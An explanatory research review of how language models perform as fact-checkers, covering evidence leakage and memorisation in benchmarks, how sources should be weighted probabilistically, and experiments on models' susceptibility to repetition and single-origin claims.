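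When researchers test models on claims that professionals have already checked, they can try to hide the published verdicts but may not fully succeed. Sahitaj and colleagues excluded well-known American fact-checking sites from their search, along with any result that mentioned words such as "PolitiFact", "fact-check" or "debunk". This left 667 of their 17,856 claims with no evidence.

Another method keeps the fact-checking article but removes its conclusion. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to delete every sentence that stated or strongly implied the verdict. The remaining text is still easier to use than ordinary web pages because a professional has already picked out the relevant evidence. Experiments in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* suggest that this helps a great deal, since a system's accuracy fell by 17 to 29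 percentage points when it had to search AVeriTeC's full collection of pages instead of using the evidence that annotators had selected.

Blocking fact-checks doesn't remove later news reports that settle the matter. Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, give the example of the claim that Covid-19 was made in a laboratory. Facebook removed posts saying so in early 2020 and allowed them again in May 2021, when the idea had begun to get serious attention. A model that searches today can use information that no fact-checker had in 2020.

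Lu and Setiawan tried to date the evidence in AVeriTeC, whose search tool was supposed to show annotators only pages older than the claim. Of the pieces they could date reliably, 19 per cent were newer than the claim. Removing the newer evidence, along with any the researchers couldn't date, lowered accuracy on true-or-false verdicts from 84.4 to 78.2 per cent. They attribute about half of that drop to hindsight. The rest arose because the removal also left the model with less evidence, and with none for more than half of the claims. On a second dataset, where few pages were newer than the claims, the same removal made almost no difference.

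A model can also remember an answer from its training. To test this, Lu and Setiawan gave Qwen3-14B, a 2025 model, claims without evidence, then replaced the names in the claims with placeholders. The model then recognised only 13 per cent of the supported claims as supported, down from 42 per cent. Its overall accuracy fell only from 71 to 68 per cent, because it called more claims false and most of them were false.

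This shows that the model relied on the names, but not necessarily that it had memorised the verdicts. One test claim was that Russia had developed a new vaccine against Covid-19. Without "Russia" and "Covid-19", even a well-informed person couldn't check it. But Lu and Setiawan also ran the test on an older model that could not have known the outcomes. Its results moved in the opposite direction, which makes memory a more likely explanation.

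### True or false in 30 languages

*Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 61,514 claims published in 30 languages between 2007 and 2024. The models were asked to answer "true", "false" or "no verdict" and were given no evidence, so they could rely only on their training and the wording of the claim. GPT-4o declined to judge 43 per cent of claims but has an accuracy of 73 per cent, so the accuracy figures must leave out declined claims. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives correct verdicts as a share of all claims.

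| Model | Declined to judge | Accuracy on the rest | Correct, of all claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 73.3% | 42% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.6% | 69.4% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.4% | 63.8% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.6% | 54.6% | 41% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 36.7% | 53.4% | 34% |

GPT-4o had the highest accuracy on the claims it judged, but GPT-3.5 Turbo gave far more correct verdicts. Which is better depends on how much harm a wrong verdict does. If GPT-4o mostly declined the hardest claims, its accuracy was also measured on an easier set than the other models judged. A fair comparison would use only the claims that all five models judged.

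Saju and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to sort the claims into those stated as facts and those expressed as opinions. They found no clear pattern in which kind the five models declined to judge more often, but all five were less accurate on claims stated as facts. GPT-4o, for example, got 65 per cent of these right and 79 per cent of the opinions. For GPT-3.5, the difference remained after the researchers controlled for language, age and the fact-checkers' label. They suggest that models judge partly by tone and plausibility, which would help more with a loaded opinion than with a plain statistic.

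GPT-3.5's error rate also varied by language, from 12.5 per cent in Dutch and 17 per cent in German to 46 per cent in Arabic and 50 per cent in Serbian. Some of this variation may come from the topics that fact-checkers in each country choose. The model made more errors on the economy and the environment (37 per cent) than on health (22 per cent), so its error rate would be lower in a country whose fact-checkers mostly cover health rumours, even if the model handled the language no better.

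The results also depend on how the researchers grouped the ratings into two categories. Saju and colleagues counted "half true" as false, while Sahitaj and colleagues counted it as mostly true, so a model that called a half-true claim false would be marked correct in the first study and wrong in the second.

Surprisingly, the GPT models did better on claims newer than their training data. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 72.6 to 80.5 per cent, although a model that relied on verdicts in its training data should have done worse. Saju and colleagues point out that OpenAI may have updated the model after the official cutoff date, and that a new claim can be about an old event. A larger share of the newer claims may also have been false, in which case a model that tends to answer "false" would score higher without being any better at telling true claims from false ones.

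### Newer models and newer claims

Models from late 2025 and early 2026 have narrowed the gap with professional ratings on simple verdicts, even for claims newer than their training data. No result from these models shows that the gap has closed for graded ratings. The strongest models of late 2026 may do better, but these tests did not include them.

The best evidence comes from *VeriTaS*, which adds new claims every three months. Its set for the first quarter of 2026 has 1,000 claims, many with images or videos. Half are acceptable as presented and half are false or misleading, so a model that always gave the same answer would be right half the time. The models could search only for pages published before the claim, which should exclude any fact-check written in response to it.

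The table shows how often each model's score, from −1 to 1, fell in the correct range (negative, uncertain or positive). It also gives the mean squared error, which weights confident mistakes heavily. A model that always answered "uncertain" would have an error of about 1, and a perfect model would have 0.

| Model | Accuracy, no search | Accuracy, search | Error, no search | Error, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
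| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.4% | 90.5% | 0.632 | 0.275 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.2% | 89.6% | 0.453 | 0.183 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.1% | 82.9% | 0.636 | 0.388 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.0% | 77.1% | 0.701 | 0.353 |
| GPT-4o | 45.3% | 59.6% | 0.826 | 0.841 |

With search, the two best models were right about 90 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for GPT-4o. A date filter should have kept them from copying later fact-checks, but Lu and Setiawan cite work showing that search engines' own date filters let newer pages through. Without search, the models' errors on a larger set of claims rose from about 0.6 to above 0.8 after their training cutoffs, so older claims give them an advantage.

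GPT-4o's results also bear on the question DeVerna and colleagues left open. Search greatly improved its score on old PolitiFact claims, whose fact-checks were online. In VeriTaS, search made its error slightly larger overall, and on claims without images or videos the error fell only from 0.560 to 0.547. The two tests used different search tools and claims, so the comparison isn't clean, but the results are what one would expect if much of GPT-4o's improvement on the PolitiFact claims came from finding published fact-checks.

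Another test of new claims gave much lower scores. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used 901 English claims from fact-checks published in the last quarter of 2025. Six models wrote a fact-check of each claim from memory, and the study compared their evidence with the evidence in the professional article. Depending on the model, 17 to 29 per cent of the claims were at least partly answerable this way. One was that Barron Trump had announced a run for the Senate in 2028. The claim was new, but a model could reject it using his birth year, 2006, and the minimum age for senators, 30.

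All six models did worse on claims they could not answer from memory. Gemini 3 Flash's macro F1 fell from 0.61 to 0.50, although the drop for GPT-5.2 was not statistically significant. Answering from memory can involve background knowledge that any fact-checker uses, such as the minimum age for senators, although He et al. call the claims that models can answer this way "contaminated". The models may also have done worse on the other claims because those claims are harder.

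On the 154 claims that none of the models could answer from memory, no model achieved a macro F1 above 0.56, even with web search. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest accuracy, at 64 per cent. Always answering "refuted" would have been right 68 per cent of the time, though with a macro F1 of only 0.27.

Gemini 3 Flash did far better in VeriTaS, and the software used to run it explains little of the difference. He and colleagues ran their models in a fact-checking system called DEFAME, and VeriTaS reports 87 per cent accuracy for Gemini 3 Flash in the same system. Differences in the claims and labels probably matter more. About a fifth of He and colleagues' 154 claims were labelled "not enough evidence", a label that almost never occurs in VeriTaS.

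In two other tests, models leaned heavily towards one answer. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) used GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, to score how misleading 2,159 PolitiFact claims were, none of them rated "half true" by PolitiFact. With a cutoff score chosen on the same claims, the model caught 91 per cent of the false and mostly false claims but accepted only 66 per cent of the true and mostly true ones. Its macro F1 was 0.725. In *CAAFC* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B had the opposite problem. It recognised only 18 per cent of the false claims published after its release in December 2024, even with evidence from a search.

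VeriTaS balances its claims to avoid rewarding a lean of this kind. Fact-checkers publish few checks of true claims, so GPT-5.2 and Gemini models wrote corrected versions of false claims to fill most of the "acceptable" half. Models also converted the professional verdicts into scores, and the researchers dropped claims on which those models disagreed strongly. People who checked 204 of the remaining claims reached the same broad verdict 97.5 per cent of the time, so the labels are probably sound.

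The filtering may have removed some of the hardest cases, though. Few partly true claims remain, so a model could do very well on VeriTaS and still be bad at recognising half-truths. Of the 25,000 claims in the whole collection, 94 have an uncertain overall verdict and 192 count as misleading because they leave out important context.

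## Why should a primary source count for more than a weak one?

A primary source usually deserves more weight because fewer people have had a chance to distort it, and because the weaker sources that contradict it may all be repeating one another. But being close to the matter doesn't make a source accurate, and enough independent weak sources can outweigh a strong one.

### Distance and accuracy

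A primary source is an original record, such as a dataset, law, study, transcript or eyewitness account. A secondary source is a report on a primary source or on another report. The same document can be either, depending on the claim. A newspaper article is a secondary source on unemployment but a primary source on what the newspaper printed.

These terms describe only a source's distance from the matter. Its reliability, its independence from other sources and its relevance to the claim are separate questions. Suppose a company says that the river below its factory is clean:

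| Source | Distance | Other considerations |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own tests of the river | Primary | The company benefits from a good result |
| Ten news articles quoting those tests | Secondary | They add no evidence to the tests |
| A regulator's tests of another river | Primary | They may be accurate but concern the wrong river |
| A scientist's review of every test of the river | Secondary | It may be the best source of the four |

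Distance from the original source still matters because every retelling can introduce a mistake. Suppose an official record answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90 per cent of the time, and anyone who passes the answer on accidentally reverses it 10 per cent of the time. The first retelling is correct 82 per cent of the time, and a second one based on the first is correct about 76 per cent of the time. A reporter who only relays the record can't make it more accurate, but the scientist in the table can improve on any single test by comparing them all.

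### When a primary source misleads

A company's account of itself is often the only record of its internal figures, but the company chose what to measure and publish. It could report every number in the river tests correctly and still mislead readers by taking all its samples on days when the factory was closed. A document in an official archive can still be a company's own account, as are the reports that companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The legal penalties for lying in those reports are a reason to trust them more than a press release.

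A single small study can mislead even if nobody involved has an interest in the result. Suppose researchers give a useless drug to ten patients and a placebo to another ten, and each patient has a 50 per cent chance of recovering anyway. The drug group will have at least three more recoveries than the placebo group about 13 per cent of the time, by luck. With 100 patients in each group, a lead of 30 recoveries would almost never happen by luck. A review that combines many small studies is a secondary source, but it is usually a better guide than any one of them.

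A good primary source can be misread. Ghafoor and colleagues gave GPT-5 and other models false health claims that all cited real studies but misrepresented them. People can also misread official statistics, for example by missing a change in who counts as unemployed or by relying on a first estimate that the agency later revises.

### What professional fact-checkers require

The most widely shared sourcing rules are in the International Fact-Checking Network's *The commitments of the Code of Principles*. Signatories must use the best available primary sources where suitable ones exist, and explain any use of a secondary source. They must check the key elements of a claim against more than one named source, unless only one is relevant. They must tell readers about any interests that could affect a source's evidence. These rules are among the 31 criteria that independent assessors use to judge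 applicants.

In February, 141 organisations in 71 countries answered the survey behind the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of Fact Checkers* (2026). They made up 77.5 per cent of the signatories to these rules, so there were about 180 signatories in total.

The rules cover sources' distance and reliability better than their independence. Two named sources satisfy the code even if both got their figure from the same dataset, although a careful fact-checker would notice.

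FactCheck.org's *Our Process* (2025) lists primary sources that its writers use, such as roll-call votes from the offices of the House Clerk and Senate Secretary, employment data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics and tax data from the tax authority. The writers also use analyses by nonpartisan bodies such as the Congressional Budget Office, and consult outside experts.

In *PolitiFact’s checklist for thorough fact-checking*, Holan (2022) explains that reporters can use earlier fact-checks to find sources, which they then confirm for themselves. Holan also explains that an ordinary web search can miss records in specialised databases, such as those of political donations. To avoid misreading data, Holan recommends consulting experts, and suggests asking each one to name a respected colleague who might disagree.

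PolitiFact also uses on-the-record interviews and lists its sources with every rating. According to Ballotpedia's archived comparison, PolitiFact bars off-the-record sources, whereas the Washington Post's Fact Checker sometimes cited anonymous ones. Its writer, Glenn Kessler, also preferred not to consult experts, even on complex data. Fact-checkers who agree on the value of original records can therefore disagree about who should interpret them.

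### Fact-checkers and automated systems

For *Show Me the Work*, Greta Warren and two colleagues interviewed ten professional fact-checkers from five continents in June and July 2024. The fact-checkers treated finding primary sources as the crucial part of gathering evidence. One from Poland said he would get migration statistics from migration officials rather than cite a news report that quoted them. A Ukrainian journalist avoided related news articles because "media will provide interpretation".

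Another Polish interviewee, the director of a fact-checking organisation, said that with data, "the more raw, the better". But he also checked how the data was collected, whether anyone had criticised the method and whether the figures covered the right period.

Warren and colleagues contrast this with automated fact-checking, which tends to rely on secondary sources such as Wikipedia, news articles and existing fact-checks. One reason is that primary sources are often harder for software to process, since they can include photographs and video. Fact-checkers also compare sources with one another, while automated systems tend to judge each document separately and so can miss that several are copies.

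The evidence on fact-checkers comes from interviews, conducted in English, in which they described their own work, so it shows what they aim for but not how often they achieve it. The evidence on automated systems comes from earlier research papers, many of which predate chatbots that search the web. Still, when DeVerna and colleagues tested GPT-4o Search, it cited fact-checking sites and news outlets more often than government sites.

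### Turning sources into odds

The Polish director thought that it might be possible to measure a source's quality with a number. Probability theory offers a way to do this. Haenni and Hartmann (2005), in *Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources*, describe a classical model in which each source has one probability of supporting a claim if it is true and another if it is false. The ratio between the two is the likelihood ratio, which shows how far the source's report should move the odds:

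$$\text{odds after the reports} = \text{odds before} \times L_1 \times L_2 \times \cdots \times L_N$$

$$L_i = \frac{P(\text{report } i \mid \text{claim true})}{P(\text{report } i \mid \text{claim false})}$$

Suppose a blog would support a claim 60 per cent of the time if the claim were true and 40 per cent of the time if it were false. The blog's support then has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5 to 1 in favour of the claim. Suppose also that an official record would contradict the claim 90 per cent of the time if it were false and 10 per cent of the time if it were true. A contradiction from that record counts 9 to 1 against the claim.

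In this example, the claim starts with a 50 per cent probability of being true, and the official record lowers that to 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9. One supporting blog multiplies the odds by 1.5, which makes them 1 to 6, a probability of 14 per cent. Eight independent blogs multiply the odds by 1.5 eight times, a factor of about 25.6. That makes them about 2.8 to 1 in favour, a probability of 74 per cent.

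If seven of the blogs copied the eighth, they add no evidence, because they would have repeated its claim whether or not it was true.

| Blogs supporting the claim | Probability if they are independent | Probability if they all copy one blog |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 14% |
| 2 | 20% | 14% |
| 4 | 36% | 14% |
| 6 | 56% | 14% |
| 8 | 74% | 14% |

So the official record should not always win, because six independent blogs are enough to outweigh this one. But counting web pages is also wrong. A reader who does so, or a language model swayed by repetition, may treat a claim that is 14 per cent likely to be true as 74 per cent likely.

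Independent sources that support a claim count only if each report carries some weight by itself. A blog that is equally likely to support true and false claims has a likelihood ratio of 1, so even a thousand independent blogs like it would leave the claim's probability unchanged. *Coherence & Confirmation* (Poston, 2021) discusses theorems showing that, under certain conditions, agreement between independent reports cannot make a claim more probable. Philosophers have generally taken these theorems to show that each report must first support the claim by itself, although Poston argues that the theorems have limits.

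The calculation must also include blogs that deny the claim. If four independent blogs of the same quality denied it, they would cancel out four of the eight supporting blogs and lower the probability from 74 to 36 per cent. A search for the claim's exact wording can easily miss them, because it mostly finds pages that repeat the claim.

### When nobody knows how reliable a source is

Few blogs have a measured record of accuracy, and small errors in the likelihood ratio multiply when several blogs are combined. Eight blogs raise the claim's probability to only 48 per cent if each is worth 1.3 to 1 instead of 1.5 to 1, but to 97 per cent if each is worth 2 to 1. Haenni and Hartmann stress that a model of a source represents what someone knows about it, which may differ from how the source behaves.

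One response is to treat reliability as uncertain. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, assume that a scientific instrument is either perfectly reliable or no better than a random guess, and that the scientist doesn't know which. Under the same model, if a blog has a 20 per cent chance of being reliable and otherwise flips a coin, it supports true claims 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60 per cent of the time and false ones 40 per cent of the time. This gives the likelihood ratio of 1.5 used above. An official record with an 80 per cent chance of being reliable gives the ratio of 9.

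In this model, what a source says also changes how much to trust it. If a source with an even chance of being reliable supports a claim that had only a 10 per cent chance of being true, the chance that the source is reliable falls to 17 per cent, because guessing is now the more likely explanation for its report. That chance rises to 33 per cent if a second independent source of the same kind agrees, and to 60 per cent if four such sources agree.

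An official record that says something very surprising deserves a second look, and independent confirmation can restore trust in it. The probability a checker first assigns to a claim also matters, because a checker who is wrongly convinced that the claim is absurd will distrust the sources that could correct the mistake.

### Hidden copying

Bovens and Hartmann call two instruments independent if someone who already knows the true answer can't use one instrument's report to better predict the other's. Blogs written by people who read one another fail this test. So do blogs that never mention each other but took the story from the same press release.

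Many sources are only partly independent, because they share some possible causes of error but not others. The philosopher François Claveau gives the example of OPERA and ICARUS, two physics experiments that tested whether particles called neutrinos could travel faster than light. Both measured neutrinos sent from the CERN laboratory near Geneva to the same laboratory in Italy, but with separate detectors. A loose cable in one detector would not affect the other, but an error in timing the beam at CERN could distort both results.

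If the blogs are partly dependent on each other, the probability that the claim is true is between 14 and 74 per cent. For example, if four of them copied one article and the other four copied a second, independent article of the same quality, there are in effect two sources, and the probability is 20 per cent.

Even a 10 per cent chance that all eight blogs copied one original, with a 90 per cent chance that they are independent, lowers the probability of the claim from 74 to 17 per cent. The drop is this steep because unanimous support from weak sources is itself a sign of copying. If the claim were true, eight independent blogs of this quality would all support it only 0.6⁸ = 1.7 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for eight copies.

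That calculation assumes that the reader picked the eight blogs without knowing what they said. If a search selected them because they support the claim, their agreement is much weaker evidence that the claim is true, since the search would have left out any blog that denied it.

A second report from the same source can add support if the source has checked the matter again rather than repeated itself. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a second positive result from the same instrument always adds some support, because an unreliable instrument gives random results and might have given a different one the second time. For a blog like the one in the example, two separate investigations with the same result are worth 2 to 1 in total, compared with 2.25 to 1 for two independent blogs and 1.5 to 1 for a blog and its copy. The second investigation adds support only if an unreliable source guesses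 afresh each time. A blogger with a fixed prejudice would reach the same conclusion twice, so the second post would add nothing.

Agreement on an odd detail can be much stronger evidence than agreement on a simple yes or no. In *Testimony* (2003), Bovens and Hartmann discuss why people sometimes find a report "too odd not to be true". When several independent witnesses give the same implausible report, it can deserve more confidence than a plausible one would.

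Suppose two independent blogs each have a 20 per cent chance of being reliable and otherwise guess. If both report that a bridge opened late, and there was an even chance that it did, their agreement raises the probability to 69 per cent. If both name the same builder out of 100 equally likely companies, the first report raises that company's probability from 1 to 21 per cent, and the second raises it to 87 per cent, because two blogs that were guessing would rarely pick the same name.

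If the second blogger had read the first, the figure would stay at 21 per cent. Agreement on an odd detail is convincing when the bloggers are independent, but copying would produce the same agreement, so a checker needs to find out where each blogger got the name. A shared spelling mistake, for instance, would point to copying.

### Reliable about what?

A likelihood ratio describes how a source performs on a particular kind of claim. A national statistics office may deserve a ratio of 9 to 1 on the number of unemployed people but a much lower one on whether a new law caused the increase. A local blog may be excellent on road closures and worthless on vaccines. Giving each website one reliability score hides these differences, and a source with a long record on one subject may have no record on the subject of the claim.

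The simple model also treats a claim as either true or false. A probability of 50 per cent means that the checker can't tell which, so it should not become a verdict of "half true". The claim about the £40 million bridge was right about the cost but wrong about the opening year, so it is half true in a sense, even if the records are certain. To reach a graded verdict, a checker would have to calculate separate odds for the cost and the year, then decide how much each detail matters.

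## How do language models weigh sources that disagree?

When sources disagree, language models tend to favour a government agency or a newspaper over a private individual. But repeating the weaker source's statement can reverse this preference. No published test seems to cover the case that matters most to a fact-checker, in which an original record contradicts a report about it.

Earlier evidence suggested that models gave almost no weight to credibility. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and three other models pairs of web passages with opposite answers to questions such as whether aspartame causes cancer. They edited the passages to see which changes made a model more likely to adopt a passage's answer. Adding scientific references had little effect or even made this less likely. Adding an opening line that said the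 text was about the question made it much more likely, although the line was no evidence that the text was right.

Wan and colleagues left out the web addresses, so the models had no information about who had published a passage. Studies from 2026 name the sources, and the names make a large difference. This change in method explains at least part of the contrast between the older and newer results, so the newer results don't prove that models have become better at judging credibility.

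### Governments, newspapers and individuals

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. All date from 2024 or early 2025. To isolate the effect of the source, the researchers used facts about 373 fictional people, buildings, companies and other entities. For each fact, such as a date of birth, they created equally plausible alternatives, producing 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts.

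They also invented the sources, such as the civil registry of a fictional town, a local newspaper, a social media user and a person with an ordinary name. They gave the model two tables that differed only in the disputed fact and asked it to choose between answers A and B. They presented each pair in both orders because a model may favour an answer because of its position.

The measure is the change in an answer's probability once the sources are named:

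$$\text{source preference} = P(A \mid \text{sources named}) - P(A \mid \text{no sources named})$$

Suppose two tables give different birth years for the same person, and a model assigns 1985 a probability of 50 per cent when neither table has a source. The researchers then attribute 1985 to a civil registry and the other year to a social media user, and the probability rises to 62 per cent. The model's preference for the registry is the difference, 12 percentage points. Subtracting the first probability removes the effect of any tendency to choose 1985 for other reasons.

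Averaged over the pairs, 11 of the 13 models preferred both government and newspapers to either ordinary people or social media users. Overall, government ranked first, newspapers second, and the two kinds of individual last. Every model also preferred a statement with any source to one marked "No source available". Newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers had an advantage, but a person's age, sex or academic title made little difference.

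This ranking compares types of institution, not how close each source is to the original record. A civil registry probably holds the original record of a birth, but it is also a government body, so the experiment can't show which of the two mattered. On another question, a government agency might be repeating a company's press release while the private individual was an eyewitness. The tables didn't include how a source knew the fact. The experiment also can't show whether the preferences make models more accurate, because both facts were invented and neither was true.

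### Stated preferences and abstention

Models do not reliably follow the sources they say they trust. Schuster and colleagues asked the same models questions such as which of two named sources was more credible, without giving them any facts to decide between. They compared 15 pairs of source types across 13 models, for a total of 195 cases. In 139 cases, the stated preference matched the direction of the model's behaviour and was significantly stronger. In 38, the model stated a clear preference for one kind of source but followed the other. Wan and colleagues had found a similar gap in 2024, when models' ratings of how convincing a passage was bore little relation to whether they adopted its answer.

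Forcing a model to choose might create preferences, so Schuster and colleagues repeated the test with a third option, "Can't be answered". This is the only justified answer when two equally plausible tables contradict each other and neither has a source. Yet eight of the 13 models gave it an average probability of 9 per cent or less. Qwen2.5 32B gave it the highest, 59 per cent.

Naming the sources changed these figures little for most models, and not in a consistent direction. Qwen2.5 32B became less likely to abstain (46 per cent), while Qwen2.5 14B became more likely to (from 46 to 56 per cent). The ranking of sources stayed the same for 11 of the 13 models. A fact-checking system built on most of these models would therefore often return a definite verdict where a careful person would say the evidence was insufficient.

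### The effect of repetition

Schuster and colleagues next set one table from a government source against a contradictory statement from social media, which they presented in three ways.

| How the social media statement appeared | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two users | 33.9 points |
| One table naming both users | 6.2 points |
| The same user's table, shown twice | 30.0 points |

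All 13 models switched to the social media statement when its table appeared twice, even if both copies came from the same user. Naming two users on one table had little effect, and the models still preferred the government. They were therefore responding mainly to repeated text.

An instruction to assess the sources' credibility and ignore simple repetition reduced the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. The researchers therefore trained one of the smallest models, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answer with and without repetition. They kept a frozen copy of the original model for comparison and adjusted the trained copy to minimise

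$$\text{loss} = 0.2\,D(\text{original}_{\text{once}} \parallel \text{trained}_{\text{once}}) + 0.8\,D(\text{original}_{\text{once}} \parallel \text{trained}_{\text{repeated}})$$

Here $D$ measures how far apart two sets of answer probabilities are. The subscripts show whether each table appeared once or one of them was repeated. The first term penalises the trained model for losing its original source preferences, and the second for changing its answer when a table is repeated.

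The researchers trained the model on newspapers and ordinary people, then tested it on government sources and social media users, with an added prompt to consider credibility. Before training, repeating an unsourced statement shifted the model's preference for a contradicting government statement by 45.9 points. Afterwards, the shift was 9.55 points, a reduction of 79.2 per cent. The model kept about 72.5 per cent of its original preference for government statements over unsourced ones. When government statements were compared with those from social media users, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 to 7.2 points.

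This is good evidence that training can reduce the bias, but the repeated tables were identical, so a simple program could have deleted the duplicates. Copies on the web are often reworded. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, tested models on both identical and reworded copies. Four models judged 80 false claims about invented people, using either one news report or three as evidence. The table shows the share of claims that each model accepted as true. In the last column, the model also received a note that all three copies were reprints of one wire story and counted as one source.

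| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three differently worded reports | Three copies with the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| Phi-4 | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

Llama 3.2 and Phi-4, two small models from 2024, accepted far more false claims when they saw three identical copies of a report, and the note did not significantly change this. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model from 2025, was not significantly affected by identical copies but accepted every claim when the wording varied. Accepting the claims could be reasonable if three journalists had worked separately, but different wording doesn't show that they did. When a note said that the differently worded reports were rewrites of one story, Gemini 2.5 Pro still accepted 36 per cent of the claims and Gemini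 2.5 Flash accepted 97 per cent.

Gemini 2.5 Pro also responded oddly to the note on identical copies. Copies add no evidence, so it should have accepted about 64 per cent of the claims, as it did with one report, but it accepted none and called most of them false. When it could answer "unsure", it did so every time, which is much easier to defend.

### Tracing a report to its origin

Researchers could test directly whether models favour primary sources by giving a model an original record and a report that misstates it, then checking which one the verdict follows. They would also need to vary who published each document. If the record came from an obscure parish council and the mistaken report from a famous newspaper, a model that favours primary sources would follow the record, while one that favours well-known institutions would follow the report.

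Two studies cover parts of this question. Ghafoor and colleagues gave models real studies and had them check false claims about those studies, so the models never had to choose between two sources. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tested whether models detect that several reports go back to one weak source.

In one example, five web pages say that the fictional town of Veramoor was founded in 1204. The pages cite one another, and their citations lead back to an anonymous forum post whose author admits to guessing. GPT-4o mini answered that the date was "widely documented", while Claude Opus answered that it came from a single anonymous guess.

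The researchers wrote 100 cases of this kind and 96 matching ones in which at least two independent primary records supported the claim. A good model should present the claim as established only in the second group. The results for the 12 models were:

| Model | Called established: one weak origin | Called established: independent primary records |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 74% | 100% |
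| GPT-4o | 72% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 70% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 62% | 100% |
| Qwen3 30B | 53% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29% | 100% |
| o3 | 5% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 92% |

The three models from 2026 (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8) never presented a weakly sourced claim as established. General caution can't explain this, because they accepted most of the well-sourced claims. Sonnet was the most cautious with these, rejecting or hedging on roughly a fifth. Claude Opus drafted the cases and GPT-5.5 helped select them, which might have given both models an advantage, but the gap between strong and weak models remained when other companies' models wrote the cases.

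Some of the good results depended on wording in the original source, such as an admission of guesswork. When Jiao and colleagues wrote every page in the same neutral style, so that only the citations showed whether the pages shared an origin, only GPT-5.5, o3 and Claude Opus still distinguished sharply between shared and independent origins. Claude Haiku and Sonnet now accepted most of the claims that had a single origin. Weak web pages seldom include such admissions, so this harder test is probably a better guide to how models handle real sources.

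Other models could identify a weak origin, but their answers didn't take it into account. When asked directly about the sourcing, GPT-4o judged 97 of the 100 weak cases correctly. But when a second step wrote the answer from GPT-4o's summary alone, it called the claim established in 76 cases. Adding GPT-4o's judgement of the sourcing to the summary cut this to three.

In all these cases, the pages agreed about the disputed fact, so *LaunderBench* doesn't show what a model does when five reports agree with each other but contradict the record. It also doesn't test whether a search would find the record. The AI search systems in *Answer Bubbles* (2026) cited Wikipedia, a secondary source, more than any other site.

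### Conflicting reports from real outlets

Fact-checkers have to weigh real sources, which are harder to control in experiments than invented ones. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (Ge, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced CONFACT, a dataset for studying how models do this. One claim in the dataset is that the footballer Paul Pogba retired from international football because of President Macron's comments on Islamist terrorism. A search returned conflicting reports from the BBC and from Mehr, an Iranian news agency that the website Media Bias/Fact Check rates as untrustworthy.

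The researchers began with 3,180 claims that fact-checkers had found clearly true or false, some of them from AVeriTeC. GPT-4 turned each claim into a yes-or-no question, and the researchers collected the top ten Google results for each question in September 2024. GPT-4 then judged in three different ways whether each page supported the claim, and the researchers used the majority judgment. GPT-4 found pages on both sides for 611 claims, and people confirmed a conflict for 287 of them.

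The annotators also rated the outlets' credibility, and they rated well-known outlets generously. Media Bias/Fact Check had marked some of the misleading sources as unreliable, but they considered about 70 per cent of those trustworthy.

Ge and colleagues tested three open models, using information about the outlets at different stages. They removed pages from low-rated outlets before the model saw anything, used the ratings to help choose the five most useful paragraphs, or placed a description of the outlet beside each paragraph when the model answered. The table gives macro F1 scores on the 287 confirmed conflicts for tests with expert ratings and prompts that asked for a direct answer.

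| Use of outlet ratings | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Removing pages from low-rated outlets | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Choosing paragraphs | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Describing the outlet beside each paragraph | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.70 |

Only the descriptions at the answering stage helped. Ge and colleagues suggest that a highly rated outlet may not have the most relevant paragraph, and that deleting weak sources can remove the misleading story that the model needs to interpret the sources refuting it. Reducing a description to a single score also loses information.

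The improvement was small. The paper's text reports a gain of ten points for Llama 3.1, but its table shows at most about four when the rest of the prompt stays the same. All the models in the table above were less accurate than a program that always answers "no". That program would be right on 82 per cent of these questions, but its macro F1 would be only 0.45.

Ge and colleagues also tried filling gaps in the expert ratings with descriptions that a language model wrote after searching for information about each outlet. They conclude that expert ratings remain more reliable, but their results are less clear. With direct answers, the added descriptions raised Llama's score from 0.66 to 0.68 and Mistral's from 0.70 to 0.71. When the models reasoned step by step, Llama's score fell from 0.66 to 0.61. They compared expert ratings alone with expert ratings plus the descriptions, so the results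 don't show how well the descriptions would work by themselves.

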